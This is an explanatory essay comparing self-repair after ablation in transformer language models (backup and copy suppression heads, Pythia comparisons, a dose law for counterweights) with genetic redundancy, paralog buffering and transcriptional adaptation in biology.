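Some of the repair comes from copy suppression heads, which suppress a token less when earlier heads predict it less strongly. GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 0.97 logits after researchers ablated ten heads. Other components accounted for 0.51 of this, weaker suppression for 0.32, and normalisation for most of the rest.

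They also compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. From each, they removed a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits to the difference between the right and wrong names. The table lists the responses of the other attention heads and MLP layers separately.

| Model | Removed | Reduced suppression | Attention heads | MLP layers | Normalisation | Lost at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
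| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

A negative number in the last column means the model preferred the right name more strongly after the ablation. The three smaller models recovered slightly more than the whole loss, while the two largest recovered about a third of it.

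The means of repair also varied, even between two models of similar size that were trained on the same text and reached a similar result. The 410M model relied mainly on weaker suppression, while the 1B model relied mainly on other attention heads, one of which provided nearly all of the positive response.

The largest model recovers less partly because it has less suppression to relax. In the intact 410M model, the copy suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits from the difference between the names, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model. The attention response is harder to explain. It added only 0.071 logits overall in the 12B model, but when the researchers prevented 34 of the responding heads from changing, the damage grew by about 0.30, so these heads were helping. Gupta and colleagues suggest that others may have been changing in the opposite direction, but they have not tested this.

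They also found less repair in larger models of another family, OPT. When they coarsely rounded the weights of the heads that copy the name, 41% of the loss in those heads' contribution showed up in the output of the smallest OPT model, and 98% in the largest they tested.

The Pythia comparison is too limited to conclude that large models repair themselves less in general. It covers one task and one training run per size, and the drop comes abruptly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The Chinchilla model is about as large as the 6.9B Pythia model, yet its middle layers recovered about 70% of the loss on factual questions. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers and tracked a single logit, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but their result shows that a model of this size can compensate for most of a loss.

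### Where there is little repair

In Chinchilla, compensation was weak for the earliest and the very last layers. The early layers mainly prepare information for later ones, so they had almost no direct effect to compensate for. The last layers have few components after them that could respond.

The usual measures are not very informative for components like these early layers. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair in terms of lost contributions to the output. If a later head restored some information that an early head normally passes on, this would be visible only indirectly, through the components that use that information. McGrath and colleagues suggest that such restoration may occur, but they did not test it. Ahmad and colleagues add that reading a component's contribution directly from the logits becomes less reliable further from the output. They think this explains why earlier studies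 found compensating components only in late layers.

Rushing and Nanda also say that previous token heads and induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, do not seem to be repaired. They call this observation anecdotal, and later evidence is mixed. Gong and colleagues ablated several kinds of heads, including induction heads, and tested whether the heads that became more important afterwards were the ones doing the repair. A head's gain in importance correlated positively with its contribution to the repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

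*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the five strongest induction heads never eliminated a model's ability to use repetition. The loss ranged from 63.7% of the benefit in one model to 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. The study describes the two small losses as compensation, but a model with dozens of induction heads doing overlapping work may lose very little when five are removed, even if the others don't change what they do.

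## Redundancy from copies and redundancy without copies

Some backup heads do much the same thing as the name movers even before an ablation, so they resemble spare copies of a gene. Spare gene copies, however, come from an actual duplication. Geneticists have measured how much protection these copies give and found that it is less than one might expect.

### Single knockouts

If paralogs buffer each other, knocking out a gene should be harmless more often when it has a paralog. Gu, Steinmetz and colleagues tested this in baker's yeast in *Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations* (2003), using growth data from strains that each lacked one gene. Losing a duplicated gene was harmless more often than losing a single-copy gene. They estimated that paralogs compensate for at least a quarter of the deletions that have no visible effect.

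Hannay, Marcotte and Vogel (2008), in *Buffering by gene duplicates*, extended the comparison to seven bacteria and four organisms with more complex cells. They defined the buffering capacity C as

C = P(survival, if the gene has a paralog) ÷ P(survival, if it has none) − 1

The yeast counts imply that about 87% of duplicated genes and 78% of single genes are dispensable, so C is 0.87/0.78 − 1, or about 0.12. C was positive and statistically significant in nine of the eleven organisms, but never above 0.13. It was 0.09 in the worm *C. elegans*, 0.06 in the bacterium *E. coli*, 0.01 in the fruit fly and negative in the mouse.

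C has a ceiling that depends on how many single genes are dispensable, so the 13% maximum is easy to misread. In yeast, C could not exceed about 0.29 even if every duplicated gene were dispensable. Only 3% of the fly genes in the comparison were essential, so C could hardly have exceeded 0.03 in flies. The difference in yeast is considerable, with 22% of single genes essential compared with 13% of duplicated ones. Still, paralogs can't explain why 78% of single genes are dispensable, so Hannay and colleagues are right to look for other sources of robustness.

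Even the difference between 22% and 13% may not be due to buffering. They point out that a cell may be less able to tolerate an extra copy of an essential gene, because the amount of its product has to be finely balanced. Essential genes would then have fewer paralogs for a reason unrelated to backup. Hsiao and Vitkup (2008), in *Role of Duplicate Genes in Robustness against Deleterious Human Mutations*, add that a gene with a close paralog may have less to do and so be essential in fewer conditions, which they call passive compensation. In their human data, genes with a paralog at least 90% identical were about three times less likely to carry known disease mutations than genes with only remote relatives. This pattern fits passive compensation and a paralog taking over equally well.

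### The mouse dispute

Early surveys of mouse knockouts found that duplicated genes were essential about as often as single-copy genes. Some geneticists concluded that paralogs hardly buffer each other in mice. Others suggested that important mouse genes are more likely to be duplicated, which would hide the buffering.

Su, Wang and Gu (2014), in *Effect of Duplicate Genes on Mouse Genetic Robustness*, attribute much of the result to which genes researchers chose to knock out. In their updated data, 44.8% of single genes and 46.3% of duplicated genes were essential. But only 1.4% of the duplicated genes in the knockout data had arisen within the last 100 million years, compared with 19.6% of those in the whole genome. Individual laboratories made most of the knockouts hoping to see an effect, so they may have avoided genes with a recent copy.

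The share of essential genes rose with the age of the duplication. It was about 23% for genes duplicated after the main groups of mammals began to diverge, and 54% for those duplicated more than 700 million years ago. Su and colleagues model this as

P(essential) = (1 − g) × (1 − e^(−λt))

Here g is the probability that something other than a paralog buffers the gene, t is the age of the duplication and λ is the rate at which paralogs lose the ability to compensate. If g is 0.5 and 60% of young paralogs still compensate, 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of young duplicated genes are essential. Once no paralogs compensate, 50% of duplicated genes are essential.

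The model explains why older duplicates are less protected, but not why the oldest are essential more often than single genes. To explain that, Su and colleagues have to assume that very old duplicates get less buffering from the rest of the genome or were more important to begin with. They describe the overall effect of duplicates as strong, but their correction for age does not support this. The correction lowers the share of all duplicated genes that are essential to 41.7%, and the difference from 44.8% could easily be chance (P = 0.21). The evidence for buffering is better among young duplicates, but few have been available to study.

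### Removing both members of a pair

A more direct test is to delete both paralogs. If each compensates for the loss of the other, deleting both should do more harm than expected from the single deletions.

Geneticists quantify this with an interaction score. Let f be the growth rate of a mutant relative to that of a normal cell, so that normal growth is 1. For genes A and B,

interaction score = f(both deleted) − f(A deleted) × f(B deleted)

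The product is what we would expect if the two deletions slowed growth independently. If a strain without A grows at 0.9 and a strain without B at 0.8, the expected value for the double mutant is 0.72. If the double mutant grows at 0.30 instead, the score is −0.42, and the two genes buffer each other. If it dies, the score is −0.72. Geneticists call this synthetic lethality, meaning that the cell survives the loss of either gene but not of both.

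A positive score means the second deletion adds less harm than expected. For example, if a chain of reactions needs two genes, losing either one breaks the chain. Both single mutants and the double mutant might then grow at 0.7, which gives a score of 0.7 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.21.

Li, Yuan and Zhang (2010), in *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast*, examined interaction scores for 494 pairs of yeast paralogs. Some came from an ancient duplication of the whole genome and the others from smaller duplications. The score was significantly negative for 39.5% of the whole-genome pairs and 18.4% of the others, compared with about 7% of randomly chosen pairs. Buffering was also stronger between paralogs, with average scores of −0.42 for whole-genome pairs and −0.33 for the others, compared with about −0.07 for random pairs.

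Some earlier studies found that buffering paralogs share surprisingly little function. Li and colleagues argue that those studies compared all the functions of the two genes, whereas buffering requires only one in common. When they scored each pair by its most closely matching functions, the score predicted buffering fairly well. Comparing heads by their overall behavior could mislead in the same way, because two heads may behave differently on most text and still be able to replace each other on the Mary-and-John sentence.

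According to these results, paralogs are much more likely than other genes to buffer each other. Yet Hannay and colleagues cite evidence that only 2% of the yeast pairs in which a double deletion is lethal or severely slows growth have detectably similar sequences. Both can be true because very few of the about 12.5 million gene pairs in a genome of 5,000 genes are paralogs. A negative interaction score is therefore good evidence that two genes have overlapping roles, but not that they have a common ancestor.

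We could run a similar test on attention heads by ablating each of two heads alone and then both together. Because heads add to the logit, we would compare the joint damage with the sum of the separate damages instead of a product. If the joint damage were greater than the sum, we could conclude that the heads compensate for each other, but we still wouldn't know where either came from.

### When a paralog makes things worse

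Some paralogs create fragility instead of buffering against each other's loss. In *Gene duplication can impart fragility, not robustness* (2017), Diss, Gagnon-Arsenault and colleagues measured which other proteins each member of 56 pairs of yeast paralogs binds. They attached half of an enzyme to one protein and the other half to a second protein. If the proteins bound, the halves came together and the cells could grow on a restrictive medium, so colony size indicated the amount of binding. They then repeated the measurements in cells that lacked one of the paralogs.

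In 22 pairs, the remaining paralog bound more to some of its partners, which the researchers count as compensation. In most of these pairs, only one paralog could compensate for the other, and it generally did so without increased expression. Diss and colleagues propose that both paralogs can bind the same partner but one binds it more strongly, so removing the stronger one leaves the partner free for the other. To test this, they made cells produce extra compensating paralog in five pairs. At the highest dose, 41 of 79 interactions involving the other paralog weakened more than a comparable control, as the proposal predicts. Rushing and Nanda similarly suggest that name mover heads usually clear a signal that a later head would otherwise act on.

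In 19 other pairs, deleting one paralog weakened the binding of the other. The two proteins in these pairs often bind each other, and the dependent one tends to become less abundant without its partner. Many such pairs probably descend from a protein that bound copies of itself. After the duplication, the two products kept binding each other, so a mutation in one gene could damage both. Across a larger set of yeast genes, deleting one member of a mutually binding pair from a small-scale duplication harmed growth more than deleting a gene with no paralog.

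A paralog can therefore make a gene either safer or more dangerous to lose. Something like this dependence also occurs in language models, where Rushing and Nanda found that ablating a head sometimes made later components do worse. But one component can depend on another without a shared origin, and we would expect this in a network that processes information in sequence.

### Robustness without copies

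Duplication cannot explain why many single-copy genes are dispensable. Some are probably unnecessary in a laboratory, where food is plentiful. For others, the cell has another way of doing the gene's job.

Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. The genetic code is a standard example, because different three-letter sequences of DNA can specify the same amino acid. Edelman and Gally argue that degeneracy is found throughout biology, from genes to whole populations. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, contrasts a boat with two identical engines, which has redundancy, with a boat that has sails and oars, which has degeneracy. Either boat can keep moving after losing one means of propulsion, but sails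 and oars have different requirements and can fail in different ways.

The evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner uses the term distributed robustness for robustness without an identifiable backup. Many parts with different roles contribute to an output. When one is lost, the others adjust and the output changes little, but none takes over the missing role. For example, if a cell loses an enzyme, small changes in the flow through many other reactions may maintain the supply of an important product.

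How much robustness comes from each source is still uncertain. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, cites Wagner for the view that much of the robustness of living things is distributed in this way rather than provided by spare copies, but describes the total contribution of degeneracy as unknown. The eleven-organism comparison gives Wagner's view some indirect support. If near-identical copies did most of the buffering, survival should depend on how similar a gene is to its closest paralog, but Hannay and colleagues found a significant relationship in only five of the organisms.

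Language models may contain both kinds of robustness. A backup head that copies "Mary" when the name movers are removed is an identifiable substitute. Repair by the final normalisation is closer to distributed robustness, because it rescales the contributions of all the remaining components, and none of them replaces the missing head.

### Sir2 and Hst1

Degeneracy and duplication can overlap, because paralogs can diverge in structure and still perform one another's functions. The yeast proteins Sir2 and Hst1 are a well-studied example. Their genes come from the whole-genome duplication about 100 million years ago, and their sequences are still 63% identical. Both proteins remove chemical tags called acetyl groups from histones, the proteins that DNA winds around, and this helps keep nearby genes switched off.

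Hst1 and Sir2 normally act on different genes. Hst1 works with a protein called Sum1 to switch off some of the genes yeast uses to form spores. Sir2 works with other proteins to silence the ends of chromosomes and the genes that control mating. *Substitution as a Mechanism for Genetic Robustness* (Hickman and Rusche, 2007) examines why deleting Hst1 activated the spore genes only modestly, when deleting Sum1 activated them strongly.

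They found that Sir2 was partly replacing Hst1:

- Deleting Sir2 alone had no effect on the spore genes they measured, so Sir2 does not normally help to switch them off.
- Deleting both proteins activated these genes far more than deleting Hst1 alone.
- Sir2 was present at one of these genes in cells without Hst1, but not detectably so in normal cells.

The researchers also made a version of Hst1 that could not remove acetyl groups but was otherwise intact. Cells with this inactive protein activated the spore genes more than cells with no Hst1. The inactive protein still occupied the place next to Sum1 and largely kept Sir2 out. So Sir2 takes over when that place is empty, not whenever Hst1 fails to remove acetyl groups.

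In a healthy cell, Sir2 and Hst1 have separate functions, and Sir2 performs Hst1's function less well than Hst1 does. Hickman and Rusche therefore describe Sir2 as substituting for Hst1 rather than as redundant with it, although geneticists usually read the pattern seen in the double deletion as redundancy.

Sir2's ability to substitute for Hst1 probably comes from the two proteins' common ancestor. The yeast *K. lactis*, whose lineage split off before the duplication, has one gene in place of the two. When Hickman and Rusche put this gene into baker's yeast that lacked Hst1, it fully restored repression of a test gene. Its protein also bound weakly to one of Sir2's usual partners, and earlier work had shown that it silences mating genes in its own species. The ancestral protein therefore probably did both jobs, and Sir2 has kept some of the ancestor's affinity for Sum1.

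Head 11.2 in GPT-2 small favours the wrong name in the intact model but becomes one of the most important heads once the name movers are removed. This resembles Sir2 replacing Hst1, but Sir2 can do so because both proteins descend from one that did both jobs. The same explanation can apply to head 11.2 only if it and the name movers also have a common ancestor.

### Common descent or convergence

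Two things can be alike because they descend from the same original or because they became alike independently, which biologists call convergence. Bats and birds evolved wings independently, since their last common ancestor could not fly. Similar function is therefore weak evidence of common descent, and similarities that the function does not require are much better evidence. Many different DNA sequences could encode a protein that does a given job, so when two long sequences agree at most positions, copying is by far the most likely explanation.

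We can apply the same reasoning to attention heads.

If two heads' attention patterns both pick out "Mary" in a sentence, the heads behave alike on that sentence, much as two animals may both have wings. Agreement across many kinds of text would show that their functions are more alike, but not that one head came from the other.

**Weights.** Similar weights seem like stronger evidence, but it matters how we compare them. A head's attention to each position depends on a pair of matrices, and only on their product. Write this product as QKᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing Q with QA and K with K(A⁻¹)ᵀ gives

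QA(K(A⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = QAA⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ

so the head behaves exactly as before. In the simplest case, we double every number in Q and halve every number in K. The pair of matrices that determines what the head copies has the same freedom. Two heads could therefore learn the same function and have quite different numbers in their matrices. If only the products match, convergence is a sufficient explanation. If the separate matrices also match number by number, one head is probably a copy of the other, because nothing in the function requires that match. A failure to match would not rule out copying, since further training could have changed both heads.

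A model's training history settles whether any of its heads began as copies of others. Geneticists usually have to infer an old duplication from the genes that survive today, but a researcher can read the code that trained a model and save its weights during training. Normally, every head starts from its own random weights, and the program never copies one head's weights into another. Unless someone has added such a step, no two heads in a model are related in the way that paralogs are.

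All heads have the same general design, and their starting values come from the same kind of random distribution. These shared features can't explain why 10.10 resembles the name mover 9.9 more closely than 11.2 does, so that resemblance must have developed during training. Merullo and colleagues found the same circuit in GPT-2 medium, which also suggests convergence because that model was trained separately from its own random weights.

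Heads in one model converge less independently than bats and birds did. Training adjusts all the heads together, so what one head has learned affects which changes to another would be useful. Two heads may therefore become alike because both respond to the same useful signal, or remain different because one already performs most of the task.

Common origin and shared function are thus separate questions, and backup heads differ from paralogs mainly on the first:

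| Pair | Common origin? | Same job before the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Two genes soon after duplication | Yes | Yes |
| Sir2 and Hst1 | Yes | No |
| Two unrelated genes in alternative pathways | No | Partly |
| Heads 9.9 and 10.10 | No | Largely |
| Heads 9.9 and 11.2 | No | No |

Four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers and can reasonably be called "redundant", as long as the word refers only to what they do. The other four behave differently in the intact model, yet some of them still help to replace the name movers, so "degeneracy" describes the eight as a group better. "Duplicate" is the wrong word for a backup head if it means a copy. The closest counterparts among genes are unrelated genes that buffer each other.

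The genetic term would fit in one situation. Engineers sometimes enlarge a model by copying trained layers and then training the larger model further. The heads in the copied layers start with the same weights as the originals and can then diverge, much as paralogs do. Double ablations in such a model could show whether heads with a common origin compensate for each other more than heads that became similar independently.

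## Compensation triggered by loss and compensation already present

When an organism or a model copes with the loss of a part, another part may have changed its behaviour in response, or it may have had the same influence all along and the loss only made it visible. A single knockout can't distinguish the two, because the damage is smaller than expected either way. Researchers in both fields have made progress by removing the same part in several ways and comparing the results.

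### Healthy mutants and malformed knockdowns

In 2015, Rossi and colleagues compared two ways of disabling *egfl7*, a zebrafish gene active in developing blood vessels. Embryos developed severe vascular malformations when a knockdown reduced the gene's expression, but fish with a mutation in the gene had no obvious defects. One would expect the opposite, because a knockdown usually leaves some of the gene's product and a disabling mutation leaves little or none.

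*Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* describes how the mutants, but not the knockdown embryos, had raised expression of the Emilins, genes that may be able to do part of the same job. Another team saw the same pattern with *actc1b*, a muscle gene. Its mutants had mild muscle defects and higher expression of a paralog, while the knockdown embryos had severe defects and no such increase.

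The defects seen in the knockdowns may instead be side effects of the method. The knockdowns used morpholinos, synthetic molecules that bind to a gene's RNA and block it, and a morpholino can also harm an embryo in ways unrelated to its target. *klf2a sh317 Mutant Zebrafish Do Not Recapitulate Morpholino-Induced Vascular and Haematopoietic Phenotypes* raises this possibility for *klf2a*, whose mutants grow up healthy although earlier morpholino studies had reported cardiovascular defects.

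Injecting the morpholino into mutants that lack the target gene tests whether the harm comes from blocking that gene. If the harm is unrelated to the target, the mutants should be affected as badly as normal embryos. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* reports that mutants without a working *tmem33* gene were less affected than normal embryos given the same morpholino, and their arteries grew longer. At least part of the harm therefore came from blocking *tmem33*, and the mutants must have had some way of doing without it.

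### How faulty RNA raises the expression of related genes

Geneticists now attribute many of these increases to transcriptional adaptation. In outline, it works as follows:

1. A mutation puts a stop signal too early in the gene. The cell still copies the gene, but the messenger RNA is faulty.
2. The cell detects the early stop signal when it tries to build the protein, and it destroys the RNA. This quality control is called nonsense-mediated decay.
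3. The breakdown of the RNA leads, by a route that researchers only partly understand, to higher expression of genes with similar sequences.
4. If one of those genes can do the missing job, the organism is healthier than it would otherwise be.

The faulty RNA triggers the compensation, not the missing protein. *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2019) compared different mutations of the same genes in zebrafish and mice. Mutations that left a faulty RNA for the cell to destroy raised the expression of related genes. Mutations that stopped the cell from making the RNA did not, and caused more severe defects. Both kinds of mutant lacked the protein, so its absence alone cannot explain the response.

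Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion by adding artificial genes to zebrafish (*PTC-bearing mRNA elicits a genetic compensation response via Upf3a and COMPASS components*). The response required both an early stop signal and a sequence similar to that of the compensating genes. *Transcriptional adaptation in Caenorhabditis elegans* extends the finding to worms. Worms with early stop signals in the gene *unc-89* looked normal and had higher expression of a related gene, whereas worms with a deletion that removed most of the RNA had defects.

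The amount of decay also seems to matter. The review *Genetic compensation* describes two mutations in the same part of a zebrafish gene, *mt2*. The milder mutation caused more RNA decay, and suppressing the decay made the defects worse.

RNA decay takes place outside the nucleus, while gene expression starts inside it, so something has to connect them. *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (2026) identifies one link, an RNA-binding protein called ILF3. The researchers found it by disabling genes across the genome to see which ones the response required. ILF3 gathers at the RNA of the compensating genes, and bringing it there artificially also raised expression. The researchers also identified fragments of the faulty RNA that can trigger the response. According to the Whitehead Institute, mutating the trigger sequence weakened the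 compensation, which is evidence against a general stress response.

Other steps remain in dispute. *Upf3a but not Upf1 mediates the genetic compensation response* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2023), a study of the zebrafish gene *leg1*, found that the response required Upf3a, a protein involved in RNA decay. It did not require Upf1, another RNA decay protein, which many geneticists regard as central to the process. The worm study found that the response also needs proteins that process small RNAs.

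Transcriptional adaptation does not always compensate. *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation by exon-junction complex proteins Y14/RNP-4 and MAGOH/MAG-1* reports that different mutations of one worm gene could either raise or lower the expression of related genes. The process appears to change the expression of genes with similar sequences, and whether this helps depends on what those genes do.

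### How common it is

Xie and colleagues report that about 80% of zebrafish mutants made by gene editing show no obvious defect, and that transcriptional adaptation may be one of the main reasons. But a mutant's good health alone doesn't show that transcriptional adaptation has occurred. *Chondroitin/dermatan sulfate glycosyltransferase genes are essential for craniofacial development* describes *chsy1* mutants that were viable and fertile, although knockdown embryos had severe defects. This looks just like the *egfl7* case, but the researchers found no increased expression in any of the related genes they measured.

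A gene that can compensate for a lost one may also fail to respond to the loss. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* describes this in the paralogs *smyd1a* and *smyd1b*. Extra *smyd1a* can rescue fish that lack *smyd1b*, but losing *smyd1b* doesn't make the fish express more *smyd1a*. In other cases the response depends on the stage of development. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* found transcriptional adaptation in human nerve-cell precursors early in their development, but not later.

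The best evidence against a universal response comes from wild yeast. *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* examined natural mutations that cut a protein short in one of the cell's two copies of a gene. The cells destroyed the faulty RNA, but expression of the paralogs did not generally increase, and for some it decreased. Because the second copy still worked, the study was a good test of a response to RNA decay but could reveal little about a response to missing function.

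### Paralogs that respond to need

According to Hsiao and Vitkup, Kafri and colleagues reported in 2005 that when a yeast gene is missing, the cell often expresses a related gene more strongly. *Need-Based Up-Regulation of Protein Levels in Response to Deletion of Their Duplicate Genes* (DeLuna and colleagues, 2010) reports that only 22 of 202 yeast proteins became significantly more abundant after the researchers deleted the paralog's gene. Almost all of the 22 came from pairs whose shared function the cell needed to grow.

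DeLuna and colleagues then changed the growth medium. The increase disappeared when the cells no longer needed the function, and it could appear when a new medium made them need it. The cell must therefore be responding to some consequence of lacking the function, such as a shortage of the product that both proteins help to make, rather than responding in a fixed way to the deletion itself.

This sort of regulation can operate before a gene is lost. Kafri, Springer and Pilpel (2009), in *Genetic Redundancy*, describe pairs in which one gene directly or indirectly represses its paralog. Suppose a cell normally has 8 units of protein A and 2 of protein B, and the two do the same job. If A falls to 6, it represses B less, B rises to 4 and the total stays at 10. Deleting A's gene removes the repression altogether, so B rises further. The repression was already regulating B in the healthy cell,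 though a geneticist who looks only at the deletion will see just the rise in B.

In muscle development, for example, the regulators MyoD and Myf5 are active in separate groups of cells, and mutations in MyoD make the Myf5 group multiply. *Repurposing of the enhancer-promoter communication underlies the compensation of Mesp2 by Mesp1* describes another case, in which an existing connection explains compensation that RNA decay cannot. A stretch of DNA that promotes the expression of *Mesp2* already contacts *Mesp1*, a paralog of *Mesp2*, during normal development, and it promotes *Mesp1* when *Mesp2* is missing.

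Knocking out one gene can raise another's expression for at least three reasons: the cell is destroying faulty RNA, the cell lacks a function, or the lost gene was repressing the other. The third is closest to what researchers have found in language models.

### Treating an ablation as a dose

An ablation that completely removes a component's signal lets researchers compare the network only with and without that signal. A later component that switches on after the loss can then look the same as one that responds gradually at every signal level. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps.

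In one study, researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, accounted for 53–57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' activations and measured how later units responded.

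Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Write m for their average and Δ for a′ − a. The researchers set the neuron to

activation at dose λ = m − (λ/2) × Δ

At λ = 1, the neuron has its normal activation. At λ = 0, it has the midpoint value, which carries no information about whether the statement is true. At λ = −1, it has the value from the partner statement, so its signal is fully reversed.

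Any other replacement value v also corresponds to a dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m is 4. On the true statement Δ is −4, and zero ablation gives a dose of 8/(−4) = −2, which is beyond full reversal. On the false statement Δ is +4 and the dose is +2, so the same ablation strengthens the neuron's signal for "false".

Mean ablation gives an average dose of zero if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements. The dose for an individual pair can still be far from zero, because the formula divides by Δ, which is small for some pairs. In the study, it reached a magnitude of 5.1. Under resample ablation, a replacement from a statement with the same truth value gives a dose near 1 and changes little, while one from a statement with the opposite truth value gives a dose near −1.

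### The dose law

Ahmad and colleagues measured what a later unit contributes at each dose by replacing its activation with its value on the partner statement, at the same dose. The contribution E is the amount by which this lowers the model's preference for the right verdict. It is positive if the unit supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. They found that

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ measures how strongly the core affects the contribution. A unit with positive γ passes on the core's signal and is called a relay, while a unit with negative γ is called a counterweight.

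One neuron in Mistral-7B has an own value of about −0.39 and a γ of about −0.40. Its contribution is therefore −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 when the core carries no signal and roughly zero when the signal is reversed. Removing the signal halves the neuron's opposition, which makes the damage look smaller, but the neuron still opposes the right verdict. The same is true of the counterweights the paper features from the other three models. The counterweights begin to support the right verdict only when the researchers reverse the core's signal far enough. Partial reversal is enough in the Llama and Gemma models, while Mistral needs roughly a full reversal and Qwen somewhat more.

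They tested 81 directions in total, their term for units that each write along one fixed vector. Most were single neurons, and the rest were mainly parts of attention heads. γ differed reliably from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

The researchers counted a reliable slope as "following the law" and did not require a good linear fit. They tested the shape separately by fitting lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and using them to predict the results at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65–91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch but weaker evidence for a straight line, because a slightly curved line predicted the same points considerably better. Beyond full reversal, the response levels off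 and the law no longer holds.

The model's weights partly predict the strength of the response. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core writes to the residual stream with the weights through which each direction reads from it. The better the two aligned, the larger γ tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. We can't tell from the alignment whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay. The alignment also predicts how much the direction matters in the intact model about as well as it predicts γ, so we can't treat it as a specific sign of compensation.

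### Counterweights and backups in GPT-2 small

The researchers also tested the Mary-and-John circuit. They varied the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 between pairs of sentences with the names exchanged, and measured ten heads in the two layers after them. Seven followed the law, all with a negative γ. Head 10.7, which suppresses copied words, had the largest in magnitude at −0.89, followed by head 11.2 at −0.13.

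Heads 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded. Head 11.10 had a curved response because it receives the name movers' signal largely through head 10.7. Controlling 10.7 as well made the response nearly straight.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup effect is the release of a connection already active in the intact model. This seems right for head 10.7, which lowers the logit of "Mary" less when the name movers do not predict it. But a negative γ doesn't always mean a component opposes the right answer. One direction in Mistral-7B supports the right verdict by about 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.30 when the core carries no signal. Its γ is negative, so it counts as a counterweight, but it could just as well be called a backup.

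The seven heads in GPT-2 include 10.0, which is itself a name mover, and 10.10, which copies "Mary" even when nothing is missing. According to the law, the name movers partly hold such heads back in the intact model. When the name movers lose their signal, these heads copy the name more. Unlike reduced suppression, this extra copying is new activity. The gene that represses its paralog works similarly.

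### The limits of the dose law

The researchers chose the directions by looking for units whose output vector promotes or suppresses words such as "true", "false" or "lie", and they fixed the list before varying any dose. This prevented them from picking units that gave the desired result, but the list is not a random sample of the model, so we can't use the count of 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) to estimate how common either type is. In GPT-2, they relied on a short list of heads that others had mostly found by ablation.

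The main experiments cover one task, with the answer read from a single token. The researchers do not know whether the same law holds when a model writes longer text. They also acknowledge that a network could contain components that are inactive in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation, and their results do not rule this out.

### Layers that oppose each other without any ablation

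Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers partially cancel each other in five of seven model families. This is more direct evidence that opposition is part of normal operation, because the cancellation appears without any intervention. They averaged over about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, including several languages and code.

Patrawala and colleagues counted a correction whenever the outputs of two neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity below −0.1. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break had about 12 corrections across the layers and the word "sustainability" about 8. Numbers, dates and punctuation had many, and the marker at the start of a text had none. The count also rose by roughly one for every thousand tokens of preceding text. They suggest that corrections are most frequent in tokens whose meaning depends on context.

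An approximation of each layer's response to small changes in its input shows what the layer cancels. A value of −1 for a direction means the layer removes exactly what the previous layer wrote there, 0 means it leaves it unchanged, and a positive value means it adds more. For the previous layer's strongest directions, the values clustered around −1 and 0.5 in pairs of layers that opposed each other, and around 0 in other pairs.

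This selective cancelling may happen because one layer writes several guesses and the next layer removes the wrong ones. In "1,808,202", for example, a layer might mark the last three digits as belonging to a number in the hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next layer would keep only the millions. Patrawala and colleagues have not tested this idea.

When they varied the strength of the previous layer's output, the next layer's opposition to it grew almost in proportion, which resembles the dose law. Once they removed this output, the next layer could write in the missing direction. This looks like a switch to compensation, but a gradual response can produce it too. For example, if a layer always adds 1 unit in some direction and subtracts half of what the previous layer wrote there, its net contribution is −1 when the previous layer wrote 4 and +1 when the previous layer wrote nothing.

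### How the cases compare

| | What sets it off | What changes | How long it lasts | Does the method of removal matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriptional adaptation | Breakdown of faulty RNA | Expression of genes with similar sequences | Probably as long as the cell keeps destroying the RNA, though it can vary with age | Yes: without the faulty RNA there is no response |
| Need-based increase | Lack of a function that the cell requires | Amount of the paralog's protein | As long as the need lasts | Probably less than the growth conditions do |
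| Counterweights in a model | A change in an earlier component's signal | Activation of a later component | One run of the model | Yes: it sets the size and direction of the change |
| Correction between layers | Nothing: it occurs in the intact model | The later layer's output, in step with the earlier one's | Every run | Not applicable |

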